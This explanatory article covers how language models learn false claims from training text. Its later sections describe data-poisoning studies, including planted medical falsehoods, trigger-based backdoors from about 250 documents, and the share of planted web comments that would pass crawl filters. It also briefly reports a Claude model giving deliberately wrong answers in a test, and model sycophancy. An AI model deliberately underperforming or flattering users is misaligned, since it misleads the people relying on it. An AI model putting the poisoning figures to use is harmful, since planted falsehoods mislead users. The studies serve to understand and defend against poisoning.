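# False claims learned by language models: how training data puts them there, and how far they can be traced and removed

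## What a learned false claim is, and how a language model produces an answer

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Engineers train it on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and people then use it to answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Much of what it writes is accurate, but some is false, sometimes because the training text was false. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, a model OpenAI had released a year earlier, what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. It answered that they may develop arthritis. Reduced to one sentence, the claim is "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", a popular misconception that many people have put in writing.

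A learned false claim is a false statement that a model makes because its training text asserted it. GPT-3's answer alone does not establish that cause, but a controlled experiment gives better evidence. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used Facebook posts from January 2020 claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that summer's bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a freely downloadable Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral text, then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and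 1 of 36 after the neutral text. Ten of the twelve questions did not mention arson. The numbers are small, and the three training runs on false posts varied (5, 2 and 8 answers out of 12), but the posts are the likely cause because the training differed only in the text.

### Other routes to a false answer

A model can also output a falsehood that no training document contains. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. The model lacked the fact, so it guessed a date. Arithmetic errors are similar. GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 because it had not learned multiplication well enough; the correct answer is 152,643.

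A false claim in a model's answer can come from the prompt rather than from training. The prompt may include web pages that a search tool has just fetched. Tian and Rizoiu write that in November 2020 Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic answers drawn from misleading online sources. They class this as a failure of source selection, separate from what a model learns in training.

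The prompt can also lead a model to give a false answer. If a user writes that years of knuckle-cracking gave her arthritis and asks for confirmation, a model may agree, even if it would correct the misconception when asked neutrally. Researchers call this tendency to agree *sycophancy*. A model playing a superstitious character in a story may make the same false claim. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a test setting in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implied that the user meant to misuse the answer.

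These causes call for different repairs. The obvious repair for guessing is to have the model abstain when it is uncertain, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out models can do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the Kalai work, tested a simple method: the model answers a question twice, independently, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, this cut the wrong answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from about 28% to about 9%, but it also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. The method works to the extent that a model's guesses differ from one attempt to the next. Answers that come from a well-learned false claim should differ much less. If a model has trained on many pages that link knuckle cracking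 to arthritis, it will tend to give the same wrong answer both times, and the check will miss it.

An error caused by a false web page in the prompt calls for a better source, and one caused by sycophancy calls for a neutral question or training against flattery. A learned false claim would remain after these fixes because it is in the model itself. To correct it, somebody has to change the model or override its output every time the subject comes up. It is therefore worth identifying the kind of error before attempting a repair, and the tests for this use repeated, reworded and hostile questioning.

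These categories are not completely separate, because the model also learned from training text what the superstitious character would say about knuckles. A claim counts as a learned false claim when the model states it as its own answer to a plain question.

### How text changes a model

A model consists of *weights*, millions or billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. In training, the model receives a passage cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm computes the penalty −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the passage is true, so training on "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" makes "arthritis" slightly more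 probable after "Cracking your knuckles causes". Training on a page that debunks the idea has the opposite effect.

Developers first train a model on a vast general collection of text. This stage is called *pretraining*, and it produces a base model. *Continued pretraining* extends this training to new documents. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts or question-answer pairs. Developers of chat assistants add further stages in which human or automated ratings reward better answers. Everything after pretraining is usually called *post-training*. A false claim can enter at any stage, but most of the text is used in pretraining, and that text is the least checked.

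### From a question to an answer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Every layer adds its output to this vector, and the running total at each token's position is called the *residual stream*. A layer has two parts. Its *attention heads* copy information from one position to another. In "Cracking your knuckles causes", they can bring information about "cracking" and "knuckles" to the position of "causes", where the model predicts the next token. The layer's second part, the *MLP layer* (short for multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately, and researchers often describe it as a store of facts. The numbers the network computes as it processes a text are its *activations*. They change with every text, while the weights stay fixed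 after training.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained a small transformer with 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer, a residual stream 768 numbers wide, and 86 million weights in total. DeepSeek-V3, the model in the birthday example, has about 600 billion weights.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A program then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and the whole process runs again. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. Such products become tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

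log P(answer) = log p(first token) + log p(second token, given the first) + …

This sum is the answer's *log-probability*. It is always zero or negative, and a value closer to zero means a more probable answer. Researchers can use it to measure how much probability a model assigns to a claim without waiting for the model to write it.

Whether a false answer scores higher than a true one can depend on whether the log-probabilities are adjusted for length. In an invented example, after "Cracking your knuckles causes", a model gives "arthritis" a probability of 0.25 and gives the three tokens of "no lasting harm" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The total log-probabilities are −1.39 and −2.41, so the false answer scores higher. Many studies divide the total by the number of tokens to avoid penalising long answers. With the same model, the true answer then scores higher, at −0.80 against −1.39.

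A comparison of two named answers also leaves out everything else the model might write. In three model families, Tian and Rizoiu found responses that asserted a false capital for a country although the true capital scored higher, and never the opposite. Krestnikov points out that such comparisons are biased in favour of truth. If half of a model's probability goes to the correct answer and the other half is spread over ten different errors, the correct answer is much more likely than any single error, but the model is still as likely to be wrong as right. He trained an 86-million-weight model on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a random error. The model gave a higher probability to the correct solution in 87.4% of such pairs. When he summed over every error that could have occurred, the correct solution had only 59.0% of the probability.

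### TruthfulQA and the imitative falsehood

Lin and colleagues introduced the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training distribution. A model that predicted its training text perfectly would often produce such answers. The knuckle claim fits the definition, but the multiplication error does not, because no body of writing gives 14812 as the product. Larger models fit their training text more closely, so Lin and colleagues predicted that errors of poor learning would become rarer with size and imitative falsehoods would become more common.

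To test this, the researchers wrote TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. They began with questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used what they had learned to write another 380 without first testing them on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes, and the researchers scored informativeness separately. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access and two minutes per question.

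Within each family, the largest models were generally the least truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family scored 17% lower than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. This example also shows a weakness in the result, since a small model can score well by saying nothing useful. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where models can't score well by being vague, but no model did significantly better than chance on that version.

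A more serious worry is that Lin and colleagues kept questions that the largest GPT-3 model got wrong, so the results might reflect only that model's quirks. But the trend also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, which they had not used to filter the questions. Paraphrasing the questions barely changed the scores. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn a question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they usually do. Odd wording is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the researchers grant that the models might still have some weakness in handling the questions' meaning that is unrelated to imitation.

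The trend for larger models to be less truthful was found in models from around 2021 and has not lasted. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025) reports that the most capable models now often score highest on the benchmark, and that scores seem to improve with size even among base models, though it leaves open how far this holds when base models have to write their own answers. Post-training accounts for part of the change, since base models score well below chat models of the same general ability. The idea behind the trend, that accurate prediction of false text produces false answers, does not depend on the trend itself. Larger models may also be better at learning which sources are reliable, which would counteract this effect.

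The benchmark itself has proved less reliable. Its multiple-choice version originally compared the log-probabilities of separate answers, but many users came to show a model all the options at once. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on that version without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators responded with a new version that pairs one true answer with one false one. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) then separated the true answers from the false with 68.9% accuracy, again without the question, using six surface features such as length, hedging and the number of negations. The paper's project page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly to be expected, since the right reply to a misconception is often "no".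 Namjoo and colleagues released a reduced set of 476 pairs, on which their method's accuracy falls to 52.2%, close to chance.

A good TruthfulQA score is therefore only modest evidence that a model has learned few false claims in general. The questions cover well-known misconceptions, which developers can train against. They do not test whether a model repeats the story of the 180 arsonists.

### Errors that need no false text

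It would be tempting to conclude that clean training text would produce a model free of falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that it would not. Suppose that every training text is valid. Call the set of valid texts V and the set of plausible but erroneous texts E. Now imagine a sorting test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from E. The model's own probabilities do the sorting: a text counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their theorem states:

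error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

The first kind of sorting mistake in the proof is an error above the threshold. The model generates such an error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least double its weight in the test. The second kind, a valid text below the threshold, leads to errors less directly. If some share of the training distribution lies below the threshold, a well-calibrated model puts about the same share of its output there. Valid texts below the threshold have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of that share must be errors. The term δ measures how far the model is from calibration at this threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small.

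A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and if the training text omits it, no pattern helps a model pick the right one. A calibrated model that does not always abstain will then often give a wrong date. For such arbitrary facts, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give that answer the same zero as a wrong one, which rewards guessing.

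The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when it does contain them, and they list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of false output, but they consider the point self-evident and don't treat it formally. They add that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The theorem builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala that goes further in setting truth aside. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a "fact" in that framework is any statement that the distribution of training documents can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. By that standard, a model that was trained on the sentence "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" and repeats it has made no error. The theory explains why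 a model may get a fact wrong if it appears only once in the training text, but not which version the model will repeat when thousands of pages make the knuckle claim and others deny it.

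## How repetition and competing versions decide what a model learns

Suppose that 70 of 100 training pages complete "Cracking your knuckles causes" with "arthritis" and the other 30 complete it with "no harm". To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each ending as one token and ignore all other endings. If the model gives "arthritis" a probability of *p*, its average penalty over the 100 pages is

−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*)

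The average penalty is lowest when 0.7/*p* equals 0.3/(1 − *p*), which happens at *p* = 0.7. With natural logarithms, it is then 0.61. A model that gave "arthritis" only 0.3 would be closer to the truth, but its average penalty would be 0.95, and further training would push it back towards the falsehood. Next-word training pulls a model towards the proportions in its text. Even if the model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, this training does not require it to output the true ones.

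The proportions can differ between contexts. If most of the 30 accurate pages come from medical sites, the model can lower its penalty by predicting "no harm" after text that resembles a medical site and "arthritis" after text that resembles a forum. It then holds both versions, and the style of a question can affect which one it gives. Style may also affect which version wins overall. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) examines models trained on conflicting statements. According to Krestnikov's summary, the models favoured statements with a more formal style and higher surface quality. That helps accurate claims when accurate sources are better written, but it would equally help false claims written in polished prose.

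The truth has other indirect advantages. It may appear on more pages. Accurate pages also give the same answer, while mistaken ones often give different wrong answers. In a subject such as arithmetic, the correct answer follows from rules that the model can learn from other examples.

### How many exposures a fact needs

In an early study of repetition, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more of these documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text. Models have since grown a great deal, but a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026),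 *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describes persistent failures on rare knowledge.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied the process behind this correlation in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*. Training on a passage that contains a fact raises the probability the model gives to that fact. As training moves on to other text, the model forgets along a power law, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. On this account, a fact lasts if new exposures arrive before the earlier gains have faded. A fact that appears on a handful of pages among billions mostly fades between exposures.

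The most direct counts of how many repetitions a model needs to learn a fact come from experiments with invented people. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) invented 20,000 people with six facts each, such as a birth city and an employer, and used templates to generate between 1 and 256 short biographies of each person. They mixed the biographies with ordinary web text to make a billion tokens of training data, 7.2% of it biographies, and trained a transformer with about 40 million weights on it from scratch. To test a fact, they gave the model the start of a sentence from a biography and checked whether it predicted the first token of the answer. The model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures.

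These numbers depend on the training set-up. When Lu and Zhang trained on biographies alone, the steep part of the curve seems to have come much earlier, at around two to four exposures. When they trained on the web mixture with 4-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, the model needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. Their largest model had about 100 million weights, so the range of 10 to 100 exposures shouldn't be applied to commercial models. Those models probably do have a threshold region, though, below which a claim has little effect and above which further copies add little.

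A developer who watches only the average penalty, usually called the *loss*, could easily miss this learning. The 4-bit model's loss on web text was only about 2% higher than the 16-bit model's. In the biography-only runs, half of the tokens that state a fact were about people who appeared 256 times. Both models had learned these people, so failing to learn the rare ones barely changed the average. Likewise, the loss curve should look nearly the same whether or not a model learns a false claim that appears on fifty pages.

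*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) measured recall in finished models by checking more than 8,900 scholarly references produced by 38 of them. The quality of recall followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against a combination of the number of weights and the amount of training text on the topic, both on a logarithmic scale. These two measures explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within single families. Much of the variation left unexplained across families therefore reflects differences in how developers build their models.

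### What frequency leaves unexplained

Searching for names is an unreliable way to count how often a text states a fact. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses a sentence that calls the football team "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also returns the city. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled every mention of a person, place or thing in English Wikipedia, including nicknames and pronouns, and trained models of up to one billion weights on the labelled text. They could then look up every passage that mentioned both a given subject and its answer. The number of such passages predicted a model's accuracy better than the number of passages about either one alone or the number of people who viewed the Wikipedia page. Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 such passages, but size made little difference for rarer facts.

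Frequency alone did not determine whether the model learned or retained a particular fact, though. Gottesman and colleagues compared copies of the largest model saved 20,000 training steps apart. Between copies, the model newly learned 8% of the facts that had appeared in only one to ten passages during that interval, and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared in more than 1,000. Learning was also fastest at a later stage for facts about countries than for facts about religion.

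How passages name things may be part of the explanation. Among facts with more than ten shared passages, those the model got right had a somewhat larger share of passages that named both parties outright ("Donald Trump" rather than "the 47th president" or "he"). The gap was widest for the most frequent facts. If explicit naming helps the model learn, a false claim would do more damage in pages that spell out the names than in pages that refer to the parties indirectly. Gottesman and colleagues found only a correlation, and they suggest testing whether it is causal by replacing the indirect mentions with explicit ones.

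Learning is less steady in continued pretraining. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three chat models, with between one and eight billion weights, on the latest revisions of 9,171 Wikipedia articles connected with 100 people and places. After each pass through the articles, they asked the models ten questions about each person or place. The loss fell steadily, but recall rose and fell as the models repeatedly learned facts and then lost them. They also trained the smallest model for 100 passes on the 100 main articles alone. Recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, even though the loss never went back up. All of these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so full training might be steadier.

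Mousavi and colleagues conclude that earlier exposure is the strongest predictor of whether a model picks up new facts about an entity. Their average recall scores support this less strongly than their counts of learned entities. They count an entity as learned once recall reaches 60%, and few rarely mentioned entities got that far. But at each model's best point, average recall had risen by 9, 3 and 11 percentage points for the rarely mentioned entities, which started from lower recall, compared with 7, 3 and 12 for the frequently mentioned ones.

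A model can also learn one part of a claim well before another. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references and checked each by hand. Only 15 were fully correct, while 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong. Accuracy began to rise at around 90 citations and levelled off near 1,200. The model got titles and first authors right for less-cited papers, but journal names, volumes and page numbers only for papers with far more citations. The sample is small and citations are only a proxy for repetition in the training text, but the same pattern is plausible for false claims. A model might learn a false claim that arsonists caused a fire long before it learns how many people the police supposedly arrested.

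Frequency also affects how firmly a model keeps to what it has learned. Gottesman and colleagues gave their largest model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it continued with "Rome". It did so less often when the training text had frequently paired the subject with the original answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports the same general tendency across 31 models, although the effect varied between models and the phrasing of the question could change the result substantially. Both studies tried to overwrite true facts with false ones. If models keep to false claims in the same way, a correction in the prompt will be least reliable for the false claims that the training text repeated most.

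### Memorising a passage and learning a fact

A model trained on a false news story may be able to recite the story, answer questions about it, or both. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) separates these abilities. In *verbatim memorisation*, the model continues a training passage word for word when given the first part. In *factual memorisation*, it can use a fact in a new setting, for example to answer a question when it has only seen the fact in a document. The paper adds *stylistic memorisation*, in which the model picks up the documents' format and recurring phrases but fills them with different content.

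To study the difference, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent events. For each event, it wrote a fact sheet listing people, places and details, and then used the sheet to write news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. It also wrote questions about them. For testing, the researchers kept only the questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the document. They trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented text and 95% ordinary web text. Because that share was fixed, the models went through a small set of documents many more times than a large one.

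The fact sheets were the smallest collection in the training set, at roughly 66, so they were repeated most often. The models soon predicted them almost perfectly, which indicates that they had memorised most of the sheets. Yet in a comparison using the eight-billion-weight Llama model, the fact sheets improved multiple-choice answers the least, and the varied documents improved them the most. Raising the share of invented text to 50% or more apparently produced only word-for-word memorisation.

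The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of texts from the effect of their variety, because the fact sheets were both fewer and less varied than the documents. Accuracy also rose almost as much on questions about events the researchers had kept out of training as on questions about events the model had seen. Some of the improvement must therefore come from learning what GPT-4o's invented events tend to be like, which helps the model pick a plausible option without knowing the fact.

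With those reservations, exact copies and reworded copies seem to have different effects. Earlier work consistently finds that repeating a passage makes a model more likely to reproduce it word for word. The evidence suggests that varied wording is better at teaching a model facts it can restate, and Chang and colleagues found that models trained on duplicated text forgot faster. If a thousand websites copy one post about bushfire arsonists, a model may become able to recite the post, but it is more likely to bring up arson when asked to summarise the fires if a thousand people tell the story in their own words. A popular falsehood usually appears in both forms, because people copy the original and also write about it.

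Removing duplicates from the training data should reduce recitation of a claim more than belief in it, because reworded versions of the claim remain. *Hubble* (2025), which describes models trained on text with passages inserted at controlled rates of duplication, points to two other ways to reduce memorisation: diluting the passages in more text and changing when in training they appear. It also notes that results on several of its tests mix memorisation with generalisation, so the two are hard to separate even when researchers control the insertions.

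It is less clear whether further copies matter once a model has memorised a passage. *Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that they hardly do, but its evidence is weak. In a model with 12 billion weights, the memorisation score of already memorised passages rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as repetitions went from 0 to 60. But the researchers had used that same score, which cannot exceed 1, to sort the passages into memorised and non-memorised groups, so the memorised group would have high scores at any number of repetitions.

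### When true and false versions compete

The calculation with 70 and 30 pages had only one false version. Real errors often come in many versions, which can make pairwise comparisons misleading, as Krestnikov points out. If half of the training pages are right and the rest are spread evenly over ten errors, a model that copies these frequencies gives the truth a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. The truth is then ten times as likely as the error in every pairwise comparison, even though the model does nothing to favor true claims.

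Comparing the true answer with one false answer at a time can still mislead when most of the text is false. If four pages in five are wrong and the errors are split evenly among ten versions, the true answer gets a probability of 0.2 and each false one gets 0.08. The true answer is then 2.5 times as probable as any false one, but a model that samples its answers in proportion to these probabilities is wrong 80% of the time.

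When wrong answers are split among several alternatives, the true answer can be the most probable one even if most pages are wrong. A program that always outputs the most probable answer would therefore give the true one in both examples. But if the same four pages in five all made the same mistake and named arthritis, "arthritis" would get the whole 0.8, and the program would output it.

Krestnikov's experiments ask whether a model prefers correct answers beyond what frequency and splitting explain. For each of the 5,000 problems in his main training set, he listed all the errors that his program could have produced, 12 on average, and calculated

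share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

Because each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, a model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many errors there are. The 86-million-weight model showed a real but modest preference for correct solutions. Against random errors, it scored 59.0%, averaged over four training runs, and 59.4% on a second set of problems produced by a different program. Against only the one error that had appeared in training, the correct solution's share on the first set was 77.6%, which makes the preference look three times as large. Smaller models showed no preference on the first set, but their scores were lowered by the large amount of probability they put on solutions that had never appeared.

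Krestnikov then replaced the random errors with a consistent false rule that gave the same kind of wrong solution to every problem of a given type, and the preference for correct solutions disappeared. The correct solution had a share of 48.8% in the 86-million-weight model, and no smaller model favoured it either. The share was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Among solutions of equal length, it was 49.3%. Each problem now had only one possible error, so splitting could not affect the result. The difference also appeared when the models wrote their own solutions. The 86-million-weight model solved 52.8% of new problems after training alongside random errors, and 35.5% after training alongside the false rule.

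When the errors were consistent, the model favored the more frequent solution. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when correct solutions made up 40% of the examples, and in 90% when they made up 20%. Random errors did not outweigh the correct solution in this way. With four different random errors for each correct solution, copying the training frequencies would give the correct one a share of 20%, but the model gave it 36.1%.

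Krestnikov proposed that this happens because training favours whatever compresses best, since the training penalty is equivalent to the length of the code needed to store the text. He has since withdrawn that explanation. It predicted that one correct rule would beat thousands of unrelated errors, which take more code to store, but not one false rule, which takes no more. In his first test, he went from one false rule to two, assigned to problems at random. The correct solution's success in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, but its share against all possible errors went from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the rise came entirely from splitting the errors between two rules. In the second test, he made a single false rule longer by having it draw on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. If training favoured whatever compresses best, the correct solution's share should have grown with the table, but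 it fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. The paper's title still refers to compression, but Krestnikov now calls it a motivation for the work and says he has not shown it to be the mechanism.

A later experiment suggests that predictability matters more. Krestnikov trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion weights on problems where he varied how the wrong answers were chosen. When the choice was random, the correct solution's share was about 55% to 57%. When it depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern that the models could learn, the share fell to between 43% and 45%. The correct solution was still more probable than the wrong answer that fit the pattern. He can't tell whether the models moved towards the false system or just became less sure of the correct arithmetic.

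The correct solution can still have an advantage over a consistent falsehood. In the table experiment, the shortest rule was perfectly consistent, yet the correct solution had a share of 55.6% against it. That rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why this should help the correct solution.

All of these results come from a single-author preprint that used mostly mathematical text and models far smaller than commercial ones, and he makes no claims about commercial models. He also tested Wikipedia paragraphs in which every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". His models, with up to 86 million weights, preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not filter out a consistent substitution in ordinary prose either. He could not list every possible error for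 random substitutions and drew no conclusion about them.

The modest preference for truth over random errors may not extend to ordinary facts. In mathematics, a rule makes the correct answer more predictable than a random mistake. But a model can't use a rule to work out how many people police charged with lighting bushfires. A false figure that everyone repeats is as easy to predict as the true one, and someone who plants false documents can make them all agree.

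## How many false documents it takes, and which kinds work

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested data poisoning, the deliberate planting of text in training data. They planted medical falsehoods in The Pile, a public collection of text used for pretraining. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made models more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that when 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation made up one million of 100 billion tokens, harmful content rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer could not have detected the poisoning from those scores.

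The size of the effect is harder to judge. According to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, more than 7% of answers were harmful at the 0.001% dose, and more than 10% contained wrong information at ten times that dose. These totals overstate the effect of the planted articles, because models trained without them also give some harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a journal article that discusses the experiment, describes the prompts as adversarial, so ordinary questions might draw out fewer errors.

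Alber and colleagues, as quoted by Kowatek, also estimated that the same attack on a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That model was trained on two trillion tokens, 20 times as many as in the experiment, so they multiplied the number of articles by 20 to keep their share of the training data at 0.001%. If the number of articles matters more than their share, 2,000 might be enough for the larger model too.

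### Claims that survive later training

Most people use chat assistants, which have been through post-training, so a planted claim matters more if it survives that step. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), using models with 604 million to 7 billion weights. They wrote 50 false factual comparisons, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, and 50 product comparisons with a randomly chosen winner, such as HP over Epson. They turned these into short chats in which an assistant always gave the chosen answer, and made the chats 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set. Then they put the models through post-training for helpfulness and safety.

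The poisoned models still gave the planted answers more often than clean models did, even when questions were worded differently from those in training. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the largest model said no and gave areas of 121,500 and 126,500 square miles. Both figures are wrong, and Texas is much larger. Another planted behaviour, obeying harmful requests after a special phrase, did not measurably survive later training, probably because that training included many harmful requests with safe replies but presumably little about the size of Texas.

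The dose was large, at about 100 million tokens, or roughly a million for each comparison. Zhang and colleagues also report an effect at 0.001%, but they tested that dose only for training a model to write gibberish after a special phrase. They argue that an attacker could reach 0.1% through Wikipedia alone. Earlier research estimated that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the snapshots that developers download are taken, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the collection Zhang and colleagues drew their text from.

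### What the figure of 250 documents measures

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller number in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. With 250 such documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

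A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. None of these documents asserted a false claim. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says the result concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes effects.

The number may not carry over to false claims, because training data usually also contains text that contradicts them. The trigger presumably almost never appears in clean text, so the model does not learn from that text what else could follow it. But some pages deny that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and a larger collection has more of those pages. Suppose a small collection has 1,000 accurate pages on a subject, and a collection 20 times the size has 20,000. After 250 false pages are added to each, 20% of the pages on the subject are false in the small collection, but only 1.2% in the large one. A model that reproduces the proportions in its training text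 would give the false version far less probability in the second case.

Gibberish is also easier to teach than a false claim, because each of Souly and colleagues' documents contained hundreds of tokens demonstrating the same behaviour, while a web page may state a false claim only once. They also did not put these models through chat training. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

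The figure of 250 may be a better guide for claims that almost nobody else writes about, such as an accusation against a private person, because few accurate pages would compete with the false ones. This is plausible because Lu and Zhang's small models learned facts about invented people after roughly 10 to 100 exposures, but no experiment described here tests it in a large commercial model.

### False comments on ordinary web pages

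An attacker also has to get the text past a developer's filters. In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments posted on other people's websites would reach the training set. They started with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for pretraining, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of these pages, they replaced comments with planted questions and answers averaging about 38 words. The software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5% of the pages that remained. The estimate is the product:

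0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

This is the chance that a randomly chosen page has comments and would carry a planted one into the training set. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, of which about 6,500 would have comments. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so the estimate doesn't account for moderation and some defences against bots. It is also based only on the filters for the open Dolma 3 collection.

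Graf and colleagues' 0.13% is a share of documents, so it isn't directly comparable to Zhang and colleagues' dose of 0.1%, which is a share of tokens. A 38-word comment is a small part of most pages, so even if an attacker commented on every page that allowed it, the planted text would normally make up much less than 0.13% of the training tokens.

In a separate experiment, Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text with fixed shares of planted tokens, which favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then compared the probability of new sentences favouring the chosen company with that of the same sentences with the names swapped. When 0.1% of the tokens were planted, the largest base model gave the higher probability to the sentence favouring the chosen company in 71.5% of cases, compared with 52.5% for a model trained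 without planted text. After training on example conversations, the difference fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6.

This is weak evidence about false beliefs. The test compared ready-made sentences and did not check what the models would write in their own answers. "Citroën is the better brand for rural driving" is also an opinion that few pages will directly contradict.

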